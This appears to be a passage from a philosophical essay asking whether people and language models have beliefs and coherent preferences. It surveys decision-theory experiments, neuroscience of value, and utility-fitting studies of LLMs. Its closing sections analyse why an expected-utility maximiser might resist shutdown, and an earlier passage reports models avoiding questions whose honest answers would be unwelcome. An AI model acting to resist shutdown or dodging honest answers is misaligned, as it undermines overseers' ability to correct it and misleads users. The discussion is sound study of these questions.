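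Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that would justify calling a language model's internal state a belief. The state should be accurate on matters where we expect the model to have accurate information. It should be coherent, so that a confidence of 0.7 that the day will be dry goes with 0.3 that it won't. It should be uniform, meaning the model encodes truth the same way for weather as for geography. Finally, the model should use the state to produce its answers.

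Accuracy alone is not enough, since a state that tracks what most people write would also be right about most familiar facts. Coherence alone is even weaker evidence, since the 0.7 and the 0.3 would still add up to 1 if we swapped them. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a matter of degree and expect real models to fall between the extremes. They also acknowledge that many accounts of belief do not require internal representations, so a model that failed their conditions might still have beliefs by Dennett's standard.

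In one of Chalmers's examples, a state meets such conditions only in part. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as we would expect if it had acquired a new belief. But it did not name the Eiffel Tower when completing a sentence that began "Rome has a tower called". A person who thought the tower was in Rome would normally make both connections. Other researchers found that the Othello model relies partly on thousands of narrow rules. These results make "belief" a less useful guide to what a model will say next, though they don't show that the models represent nothing.

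### What could a language model want?

Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs and desires require both representations of the world and stable dispositions to act in ways that promote goals. They leave open whether language models have such dispositions. Their best evidence for them comes from coding agents, which are language models with access to tools for writing and running software. Such an agent can divide a task into steps, test its code and try another method when the first fails.

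Three features of these agents count against attributing desires to them. The user supplies their goal, many of them start each session without any memory of the last, and a small change in wording can change their behaviour greatly. The first seems the least serious, since an employee can want to finish a task that her manager chose. Goldstein and Levinstein take this instability in behaviour more seriously and consider two answers to it. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own desires, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different outputs. The second answer risks fitting almost anything a model could write, unless we can use it to predict what the model will write.

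The first answer resembles Chalmers's view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware, because the same weights serve many users at once and several computers may handle parts of one conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch disagrees. According to the forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, he thinks the character in a conversation, like Frodo Baggins, corresponds to no persisting thing in the world. Birch is concerned with whether anything could have a continuous stream of consciousness. Belief may need less, because a record of the conversation can carry information forward and affect later answers even if the computers change.

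Chalmers calls these entities quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that it will rain if we can interpret it as behaving like something that believes it will rain. Behaviour is therefore enough to establish a quasi-belief, and Chalmers leaves open whether the system really believes anything. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this makes the terms too easy to apply. By this definition, ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's statements back into questions, would have a quasi-desire to know more about its users. Congdon thinks that ELIZA and language models differ in more than degree, and that philosophers will eventually have to say whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief.

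Chalmers could reply that ELIZA soon stops behaving like something that wants to know more, because it doesn't use most of what people tell it. But the objection is right that the term "quasi-belief" leaves open whether a system really believes anything. In his paper on interpretability, Chalmers suggests that this question is partly verbal, since a system may satisfy some notions of belief and not others. He accepts that even a thermostat has representations and goals in a thin sense that doesn't require a mind. Searle thought that any theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats is false for that reason alone.

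Desires are harder to find inside a model than beliefs. Researchers can train a probe for a belief on examples where they already know the facts, such as which squares hold black discs in a game of Othello, but to train one for a desire they would need examples where they already knew what the model wanted. They can't reliably find this out by asking the model, because the reasons language models give for their answers are often false. For now, most of the evidence about what a language model wants has to come from its choices.

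## Do people and language models have the preferences the model needs?

Savage's theorem assigns credences and utilities only to agents whose preferences obey his axioms. Experimenters have tested such axioms on people since the 1950s and on language models for the past few years. Most people and the more capable language models come close to obeying some of them. But both break others in ways that recur across experiments, so careless mistakes can't explain all the failures.

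### Choices that no utility function fits

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make in a way that no expected-utility maximiser could. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version with smaller prizes in 1979. They asked people to imagine these choices, with prizes in Israeli pounds:

| Choice | Option | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
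| First | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| Second | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |
| Second | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |

Suppose someone takes the certain 2,400 and maximises expected utility with some utility function $u$. Then

$$u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and subtracting $0.66\,u(2400)$ from both sides gives

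$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

If she takes the chance of 2,500 in the second choice, then

$$0.33\,u(2500) + 0.67\,u(0) > 0.34\,u(2400) + 0.66\,u(0)$$

and subtracting $0.66\,u(0)$ gives

$$0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.34\,u(2400)$$

This is the opposite of the first result. The contradiction follows for any utility function, however unusually she values money. Kahneman and Tversky found that 61% of people made both popular choices.

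Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options in the first choice gives the second choice. The independence axiom, which resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, requires that a part common to both options should not affect the preference between them. Savage made the popular choices when Allais put a similar pair to him, but later decided he had made a mistake. Only someone who uses the theory to give advice can answer that the choices are mistaken. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with 4,098 people in 19 countries and found most of the same patterns, though some were weaker.

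*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that the choices do not show which axiom people reject. On the philosopher Isaac Levi's account, people may have no settled comparison between some options, and can then make these choices without violating independence.

We can also keep the formula and change what counts as an outcome. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), utility can depend on what someone would have received if she had chosen differently. Suppose that 2,400 has a utility of 1, 2,500 has a utility of 1.04, and winning nothing usually has a utility of 0. Winning nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 is more painful, so we give it −0.5. The first gamble then has an expected utility of 0.33 × 1.04 + 0.66 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.998, just below the 1 from taking the certain 2,400. The second choice has no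 certain option to turn down, so the chance of 2,500 has the higher expected utility, 0.343 compared with 0.34.

This repair is plausible because people do feel such regret. But if we could add any feeling we liked to the outcomes, we could fit almost any choice, as we could with Saturn. So the repair needs evidence of regret besides the choices it explains.

### How much of the model does prospect theory keep?

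Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 and revised in 1992, changes the formula instead. The value of a gamble is

$$V = \sum_i w_i\,v(x_i)$$

Here $v(x_i)$ is the value of a gain or loss measured from a reference point, which is usually what the person has now. In the 1992 estimates, a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The decision weight $w_i$ depends on the probabilities but usually differs from them. Reducing the chance of a gain from 100% to 99% lowers its weight from 1 to 0.912, while reducing it from 34% to 33% lowers the weight only from 0.339 to 0.334, so losing one percentage point matters much more when it turns a certainty into a risk.

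The 1992 estimates reproduce both popular choices. If 2,400 has a value of 1, then 2,500 has a value of about 1.037. The first gamble gives a 99% chance of at least 2,400, weighted at 0.912, and a 33% chance of the extra 100, weighted at 0.334. It is therefore worth 0.912 + 0.334 × 0.037 = 0.924, less than the value of 1 for a certain 2,400. In the second choice, the 33% chance of 2,500 is worth 0.334 × 1.037 = 0.346, more than the 0.339 for the 34% chance of 2,400.

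Much of the old model survives. A person still has one set of numbers for outcomes and another set, the weights, for uncertainty, and she multiplies each outcome's number by its weight and adds the results. A mentalist can still look for two kinds of mental state behind her choices. But the weights are not credences, since someone can be sure that her chance of winning is exactly 99% and still give it a weight of 0.912.

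The reference point is a bigger change, because it can move when the same outcome is described differently. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and another had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain programme. When they described the same certain programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. An expected-utility model needs one ranking of outcomes, but these answers give two opposite rankings of the same outcomes. We could treat "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes, but hardly anyone who noticed that they were the same would want to be represented that way.

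### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's choices between bets often disagree with the prices they put on them. One pair from these experiments contains a likely bet and a long shot:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bet | 35/36 to win $4 | 1/36 to lose $1 | $3.86 |
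| Long shot | 11/36 to win $16 | 25/36 to lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose a bet they are likely to win over a long shot, but ask for more money to give up the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this in every pair where they had chosen the likely bet.

Suppose the picnic planner would sell the likely bet for $4 and the long shot for $5, and that these prices are what the bets are worth to her. She is then indifferent between the long shot and $5, prefers $5 to $4, and is indifferent between $4 and the likely bet. If her preferences were transitive, she would prefer the long shot, but she chose the likely bet.

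The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit this result as applied to economics. They suspected, for example, that people had not thought carefully because no real money was involved. When the choices were hypothetical, people who chose the likely bet put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time. With real money, they did so 70% of the time. In their article, reprinted as Grether and Plott (2012), *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, they accepted that the data, taken at face value, contradict the theory of preference.

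The prices in such experiments usually come from a procedure by Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak. The planner names the lowest price she would accept for the bet, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for that offer, and otherwise she plays it. An expected-utility maximiser does best by naming her true minimum, but economists later proved that someone who violates independence may do better by naming a different price. A reversal therefore does not necessarily mean that her preferences are intransitive.

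In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to intransitive preferences, and most of the rest to people pricing the long shot too high. Asking for a price in dollars seems to make people focus on the $16 prize. This is a problem for realists about utility, because each way of asking produces its own ranking and nothing in the data shows which one is the planner's real ranking.

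Practice can make the rankings from people's choices and prices agree more often. Collins and James (2015) report that reversals persisted when Grether and Plott changed the method, but that Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996. In some experiments with repeated auctions, the gap between choices and prices shrinks as people see the results of their bids. The auctions may help people discover preferences they already had, but they could equally be teaching people to give consistent answers.

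### How consistent are people with a budget?

A test with many small decisions can measure how far someone's choices are from being consistent. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 rounds of such decisions. In each round, a computer drew a random budget line, and the participant divided tokens between a blue account and a red account. Only one account paid out, and both were equally likely to be chosen, so participants' choices also reflected their attitude to risk.

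Two rounds are enough to show an inconsistency. Suppose that in one round the planner can have 100 blue tokens, 50 red tokens, or a mixture at that rate of exchange, and she takes 20 blue and 40 red. In another round she can have 50 blue, 100 red, or a mixture, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. In each round, the mixture she took in the other round would have used only 80% of her budget, leaving room for more tokens. She therefore preferred each mixture to the other, and no utility function that increases with the number of tokens of either color fits both choices.

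Her consistency score is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if we ignore comparisons that would have saved her a fifth of her budget or less. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The average in the experiment was 0.881, so most people were not perfect maximisers but were far from choosing at random. According to the abstract of an early version of the study, Choi and colleagues found higher scores among men, young people, and people with more income and education.

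People whose consistency scores were one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. Choi and colleagues found that the association changed little after controlling for income, education, family structure, risk tolerance and personality test results. This suggests that the score measures something that matters outside the laboratory. It could be a skill, such as care with numbers, which is different from having a utility function in one's head.

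Passing the test also requires less than expected utility theory does. Someone who put every token in the blue account would get a perfect score, because a liking for blue tokens would explain her choices. But when red tokens are cheaper, she could have had more tokens at the same risk by putting everything in the red account.

### Defending a choice nobody made

If preferences are states of mind that cause choices, we might expect people to notice when they get something they did not choose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in at most 26% when the researchers included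 people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Many people explained the choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

The participants may have had real but weak preferences, since the faces in a pair were often about equally attractive. Their explanations are harder to defend, because they sounded like reports of the mental states that led to a choice the participants had not made. In later experiments, people who had received the wrong photograph became more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. Believing they had chosen it seems to have changed their preference.

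Language models can react in the same way, though less often when they can still see their original choice. In a pilot described in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 chose between pairs of answers, and the experimenter then told it that it had chosen the other one. Its original choice was still in the conversation, so it unsurprisingly detected the error in 99 of 100 cases. In one example where its first preference was weak, it accepted the false report and gave reasons that contradicted its earlier ones.

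### Does the brain store values?

A constructivist can accept all these experiments, because she never claimed that utilities exist apart from choices. A realist would like to find utilities in the brain, and in 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad seemed to have found them. They recorded from neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while the monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices.

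Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of apple juice, prefers four drops of apple to one of grape, and chooses each juice equally often when offered one drop of grape or three of apple. One drop of grape is then worth three of apple to this monkey. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad compared such values with the firing of single neurons. Some neurons fired faster as the value of one of the offered juices rose. The firing of others depended on the value of the juice the monkey chose, or on which juice it chose.

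*Representations of Value in the Brain* explains that if the brain compares options on a single scale, it should contain abstract signals of value. But finding a signal that rises with value is not enough to show that the brain compares options this way. In experiments where monkeys choose between juices, researchers calculate a juice's value from the monkey's choices, so a neuron that reflected only how strongly the monkey tended to pick the juice would also become more active as its value rose. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the data do not require the brain to store values at all, because an animal could learn directly what to do in each situation or compare options feature by feature.

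On Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's view, the brain resembles the calculating program, which stores what each picnic is worth. On Hayden and Niv's view, it may be more like the threshold program, with a very large number of rules. The two views lead us to expect different results:

| Test | If the brain stores values | If it learns what to do |
|---|---|---|
| The animal drinks its fill of one juice | The signal for that juice falls, and the animal chooses it less in every pair | Choices change only where its rules already respond to fullness, or after it learns new ones |
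| The animal meets a new pair of familiar juices | Its choice agrees with its earlier ones | It may have no settled choice |
| Researchers strengthen the signal for one juice | The animal chooses that juice more often, whatever the alternative | The effect varies from task to task |
| Researchers switch off the region with the signal | Choices become erratic | Well-practised choices may survive |

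Some results support the view that the brain stores values. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, neurons in this region respond less to an odour once the animal has had its fill of the associated juice. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that electrical stimulation experiments have causally linked the values encoded there to choices. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) switched off the lateral part of the region while mice chose between juices, which made the relative value of the juices change erratically and the choices more variable.

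The last result is evidence that the region matters, but the mouse neurons give some support to the other side. They represented value by location, whereas the monkeys' neurons represented it by type of juice. A signal that the left option is good is closer to an instruction to go left than a signal that grape juice is good would be.

Other experiments are harder to reconcile with a single store of values. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* also reports that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex often do not seem to encode value separately from other information. That experiment tested the medial part of the region and the mouse experiment tested the lateral part, so both results could be correct. But *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes conflicting results from damaging or switching off the region in general, and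 value signals in at least three other brain areas. In people, brain scans show activity that tracks the rate at which someone trades money for the chance to look at attractive faces. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reviews this evidence but questions whether people have a common currency of value.

Scientists cannot read utilities directly from even the best value signals. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes how these neurons adjust to the range of amounts on offer. If the largest offer in a session is two drops, a neuron may fire at its highest rate for two drops. If the largest offer is four, the same neuron fires at about half that rate for two. The animals' preferences between juices do not change with the range, so some later step in the brain must correct for the neurons' adjustment. The firing rate is meaningful only relative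 to the other offers, much as the planner's 10 was meaningful only relative to her 6 and 0.

The experiments therefore give realists good evidence that something in an animal's brain tracks how much the animal values different juices and helps determine which one it drinks. They don't yet show that the animal values everything it cares about on a single scale, as the expected-utility model requires.

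### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions in an afternoon, so they can look for a utility function that covers hundreds of outcomes. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options.

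The models did not always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each outcome that varies randomly around an average. If outcome $x$ has average utility $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, the probability that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability by means of the bell curve. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5. The denominator is then 1, and the model should pick the kayak about 73% of the time, since $\Phi(0.6) = 0.73$.

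The fit was better for larger language models. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of random groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose by tossing coins, a quarter of the groups would form one. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

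Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They also calculated exchange rates between outcomes and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The consistency can be explained without assuming that the models want anything. People write a great deal about which things are good and bad, and a program trained to predict their writing could learn a fairly consistent ranking from it, and could also copy their mistakes. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested five models on gambles described as gains or losses, and suggests that the models acquired the human patterns of choice that prospect theory describes along with human language.

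*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a direct test of whether language models copy human choices. The experimenters told ChatGPT and Qwen about two equally valuable currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They also said that people treat the currencies differently, and gave examples such as people preferring 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits. Anyone would prefer 28 to 26 when the currencies have equal value, so the example is no evidence that people favour Tanas. The models' choices still followed the human ones.

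### Order, wording and the chance to say "neither"

If a language model has a preference, small changes in the question should not reverse it. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, rephrased them, relabeled the options and added typos. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same.

The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first. When Mazeika and colleagues raised the sum to $10,000, it always chose the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it always chose the car. They infer that the model was indifferent at $3,000 and answered "A" because it had to give an answer, which is the best explanation in this example. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and doing so made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

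Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries with and without a neutral option, which Mazeika and colleagues had left out. On a four-point scale without one, the model favoured some countries over others, as in the earlier study. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option in 100% of comparisons.

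Forced choices can't tell us whether GPT-4o prefers some countries to others. A defender of the fitted utilities could say that it does, and that it has learned to give the polite answer unless forced to choose, as people do. But a model with no preference would also give the polite answer. We would need to know whether the ranking affects anything else the model does, such as how it drafts a plan for distributing medicine.

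Khan and colleagues found similar problems in ordinary surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for words instead of numbers, often moved five models' responses by more than the typical difference between people from different countries. In another test, models rated job applicants' cover letters, and their preferences shifted when they had to give reasons first.

Newer models have some of the same weaknesses. Buchanan and Foster (*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments, such as one with an average return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an average return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. All the models were risk-averse, to different degrees, and their choices were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an investment to another place in the list could change how much a model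 valued it. Adding a third, plainly worse investment could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This seldom changed which of the two the model preferred, unless they were nearly equal.

Buchanan and Foster also point out that we can see a language model's "utilities" directly. Before it answers, the model gives each possible word a score, called a logit. If the scores for "A" and "B" are $u_A$ and $u_B$, the odds of the two answers are

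$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(u_A - u_B)/\tau}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is a setting that makes the answers more or less random. A score of 2 for "A" and 1 for "B" gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1. This formula is identical to one that economists use for choices by people whose utilities vary randomly.

However, the formula holds for any program that picks its words in this way, including one that always gives "A" a higher score. Matching the economists' formula is therefore no more evidence of preference than Dewey's utility function was. Buchanan and Foster accept that the axioms do not follow from how the models work, and the evidence about the models comes from their tests of the axioms.

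### Tasks the model has to carry out

Economists usually trust a choice more when the chooser has to live with it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a short version of a task and a long version with exactly twice as much work. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. For tasks of the same length, models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

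In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They usually avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. When Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything, they mostly wrote contemplative essays, and the questions they liked most were designed to produce the same kind of text. A typical model would pick its favourite kind of question over its least favourite about 97% of the time. In a third experiment, models preferred professional and technical work to real estate tasks.

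Wang and colleagues argue that training does not obviously explain several of these preferences, since companies want models that do tedious work. That makes simple obedience a less likely explanation. But they could not test where the preferences came from, because they had no access to the models from before the companies trained them to be assistants. Having to do the task is also a stake only if doing it matters to the model. A person who chooses to sort 160 words has to sit through it, but we don't know whether anything similar is true of a language model.

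More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. Part of this correlation may be due to some models favoring an option because of its position. A model that always picks the first option will choose a kayak over a horse, a horse over a parrot, and a parrot over a kayak if the pairs are presented in that order, which forms a cycle even though the model hasn't compared anything. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong bias of this kind, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For work tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

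They prefer the figures for all the models because circular choices are incoherent whatever the reason. That is right if we want to predict or rely on a model's choices. But if we want to know whether the model has an underlying ranking, it matters a great deal whether the circle comes from how the model evaluates parrots or from the order of the options on the page.

### Do the fitted preferences predict anything else?

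A utility function fitted to a language model's answers may predict more answers of the same kind very well. If it measures something that motivates the model, it should also predict what the model does in other situations. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering models rewards for good work, chosen from outcomes the models had ranked highly. The rewards had no reliable effect on the quality of the work. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes work as incentives.

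The models may have had no reason to believe they would receive the reward, and a person who loves kayaks wouldn't work harder for one she didn't expect to get. The experiment still shows that we can't predict a model's effort from its ranking of outcomes without knowing what it expects.

Games give a more direct comparison because the choice itself produces the outcome. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) first estimated how much weight models gave to their own payoff, their partner's payoff, equality and the environment, then used these estimates to predict choices in the last round of several games, where no model had to plan ahead. The predictions were only partly right, and the most consistent error concerned the models' own payoffs. If a model's ranking changes when the questions become a game, a description of its preferences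 has to specify the kind of situation.

Researchers who use these methods often make modest claims for them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) combines a model's stated beliefs with fitted utilities to find out whether a bad decision came from a false belief or an unwanted preference. The models fell short of maximising expected utility, and the researchers accept that their method describes only behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating consistency tests as diagnostics of a trained system, since the results vary with the prompt, the model and the subject. A diagnostic that predicts choices is enough for a behaviourist, who asks nothing more of a utility function, but a mentalist needs to look inside the model.

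Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to read an outcome's fitted utility from a model's activations, and the probes were more accurate for larger models. But as with the Othello board, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two models' choices between tasks and found a pattern in the activations that tracked the choices even as different prompts changed them. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, strengthening or weakening this pattern also controlled which task it chose.

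This is similar to stimulating neurons in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex, and it is the best evidence so far that a language model has an internal state that works like a preference. Gilg and colleagues also told the models to play different characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the usual assistant's. A probe trained on the assistant could still predict and steer the evil character's choices. The characters seem to share an internal signal for "choose this" and attach it to different tasks, so we cannot tell from the signal alone whether a preference belongs to the model or to the character it is playing.

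## Which conclusions about ideal agents hold for humans and machines?

People use the expected-utility model to conclude, for example, that nobody can trick a rational agent out of its money, or that such an agent will resist being switched off. Conclusions that concern only what a program will output follow from its code, whether or not anyone calls the program an agent. Concluding that a person is irrational or that a machine will resist correction requires further premises about what the person can manage, or what the machine can detect and do.

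A contributor to the forum discussion *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* complains that such arguments amount to "P implies P". The contributor says theorists imagine an entity with certain properties and then show that it would have them, but most humans lack those properties, and so do existing programs. The complaint is fair, though engineers do sometimes build what a theorem describes. For other machines and for people, we have to check whether they resemble the ideal in the respects that the proof relies on. The defender in the 2012 exchange said the resemblance might fail when goals are complicated, when reasoning is hard, or when the agent is part of its environment.

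### Goals and the money pump

Someone with circular preferences can pay for a series of swaps and end up with the food she started with. This is called a money pump. Suppose the picnic planner prefers biscuits to cake, fruit to biscuits, and cake to fruit, and would pay up to 10p for each improvement. She has a cake, and a trader offers her biscuits, then fruit, then cake again, at 1p a swap. If she accepts each offer, she ends up with cake again and 3p less.

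She can escape this pump by thinking ahead. Suppose she knows there will be three offers and that the trader will leave as soon as she refuses one. She would accept the third offer if she got that far, so accepting the second would leave her with cake and 3p less. She would rather have biscuits and 1p less, so she refuses the second offer and goes home with something she prefers to her original cake.

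In 2000, Wlodek Rabinowicz described a money pump that works even on someone who thinks ahead. The trader now comes three times, even if she refuses, and always offers the food she prefers to the one she is holding. She will accept the last offer, and when she reasons backwards from there, she finds the same choice at each offer. Accepting leads to cake and 3p less, while refusing leads to fruit and 2p less. She prefers cake to fruit by more than a penny, so she accepts all three offers and pays 3p for the cake she already had.

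A program that made the same choices as the planner would lose the same 3p, whether or not it wanted cake. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites findings that language models accept trades and combinations of bets that are certain to cost them money, and that researchers can reduce such failures.

### Does avoiding losses require maximising expected utility?

Some AI researchers have gone further and argued that an advanced AI system will maximise expected utility, because otherwise it would accept trades that leave it worse off for certain. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, replied that none of the theorems people cite for this shows it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, for example, is a representation theorem like Savage's. It has four axioms for preferences between lotteries and isn't about losing money.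 The complete class theorem does concern policies that do worse than an alternative, but it assumes two of those axioms.

One of these is completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. In an example from Thornley, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but she may still have no preference. She then has a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences, because the egg and the egg with a dollar would both need the same utility as the album, even though she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

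There is also a money pump for gaps in preferences. She swaps the egg for the album, then swaps the album for the egg and pays a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. Thornley answers that nothing forces her to make the second swap. She can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down, so she refuses to take the egg back with a dollar less. If she knows in advance what trades she will face, can reason backwards, and has transitive strict preferences, this policy never requires her to act against a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that Petersen formalised this reply with a rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from every money pump.

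Critics of this reply point out that the policy makes her behave more like a maximiser over time. Once she has swapped the egg for the album, she acts as if the album were at least as good. But the ranking she acts on depends on which option she received first, whereas a maximiser's ranking doesn't.

Suppose Ann prefers the lake and Ben prefers the park, and they change their shared plans only if neither objects. Whichever they have booked, they keep it when someone offers the other. They keep a park booking even if the lake comes with a free cake, because Ben still objects. No single ranking of outcomes fits all these choices, yet nobody can use the pair as a money pump, since every change they accept pleases at least one of them and harms neither.

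An observer could easily mistake such gaps for errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a fully rational person can look only partly rational when researchers force her to choose between options she cannot compare. Tests that require a language model to answer "A" or "B" have the same weakness.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examined the whole argument. As Harris summarises it, the argument needs three claims, and Bales rejects all of them:

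- AI will avoid exploitation.
- Avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility.
- We can predict how an expected-utility maximiser will behave.

One of his reasons, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is that behaving as a maximiser can use a lot of resources and bring few benefits. If inconsistent preferences would lose a delivery robot a few pence to a trader it will probably never meet, its designers may have better uses for the computing time that perfect consistency would require. The third claim fails because any behaviour fits some utility function, so we also need to know which one the system has.

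Competition is a better reason to expect consistency than any theorem. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that systems that control valuable resources tend to be hard to drain through a series of trades, because competitors would otherwise have taken the resources already. He sees weaker reason to expect these systems to satisfy stricter forms of coherence. The other speaker still expects very capable AI systems to take free valuables. The example of Ann and Ben shows that these positions are partly compatible, since the pair would accept a free cake at the park but would not become a single maximiser.

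Coherence does rule out some behavior if we restrict what a system can value. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) considers a world where each action leads to exactly one next state and the system cares only about the state at some final time. Suppose a robot can reach both the lake and the park from the station and ends up at the lake. From the car park, it can also reach both but ends up at the park. No strict ranking of final places explains both journeys. A robot that also cared about the scenery along the way could sensibly make both journeys.

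### Why a maximiser might resist correction

The dispute about completeness affects the claim that an AI system would resist shutdown. To be useful, a system must prefer some plans to others. Suppose it prefers a good plan to a mediocre one, and we make it indifferent between the mediocre plan and shutdown. Thornley points out that if its preferences are complete and transitive, it must prefer the good plan to shutdown. If the good plan has a utility of 6 and the other two options have 5, it would sacrifice up to one unit of utility to avoid shutdown and carry out the good plan. A system with incomplete preferences could have a gap between shutdown and each plan, and so prefer the good plan to the mediocre one without preferring either to shutdown.

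Even a system that ranks every outcome, and ranks staying on above being shut down, will resist shutdown only if it can represent shutdown, has an act that would prevent it, and assigns that act a higher expected utility than allowing shutdown. A chess program may assign a higher number to winning than to losing, but it cannot take the power switch into account if its only acts are chess moves and its model contains only a chessboard.

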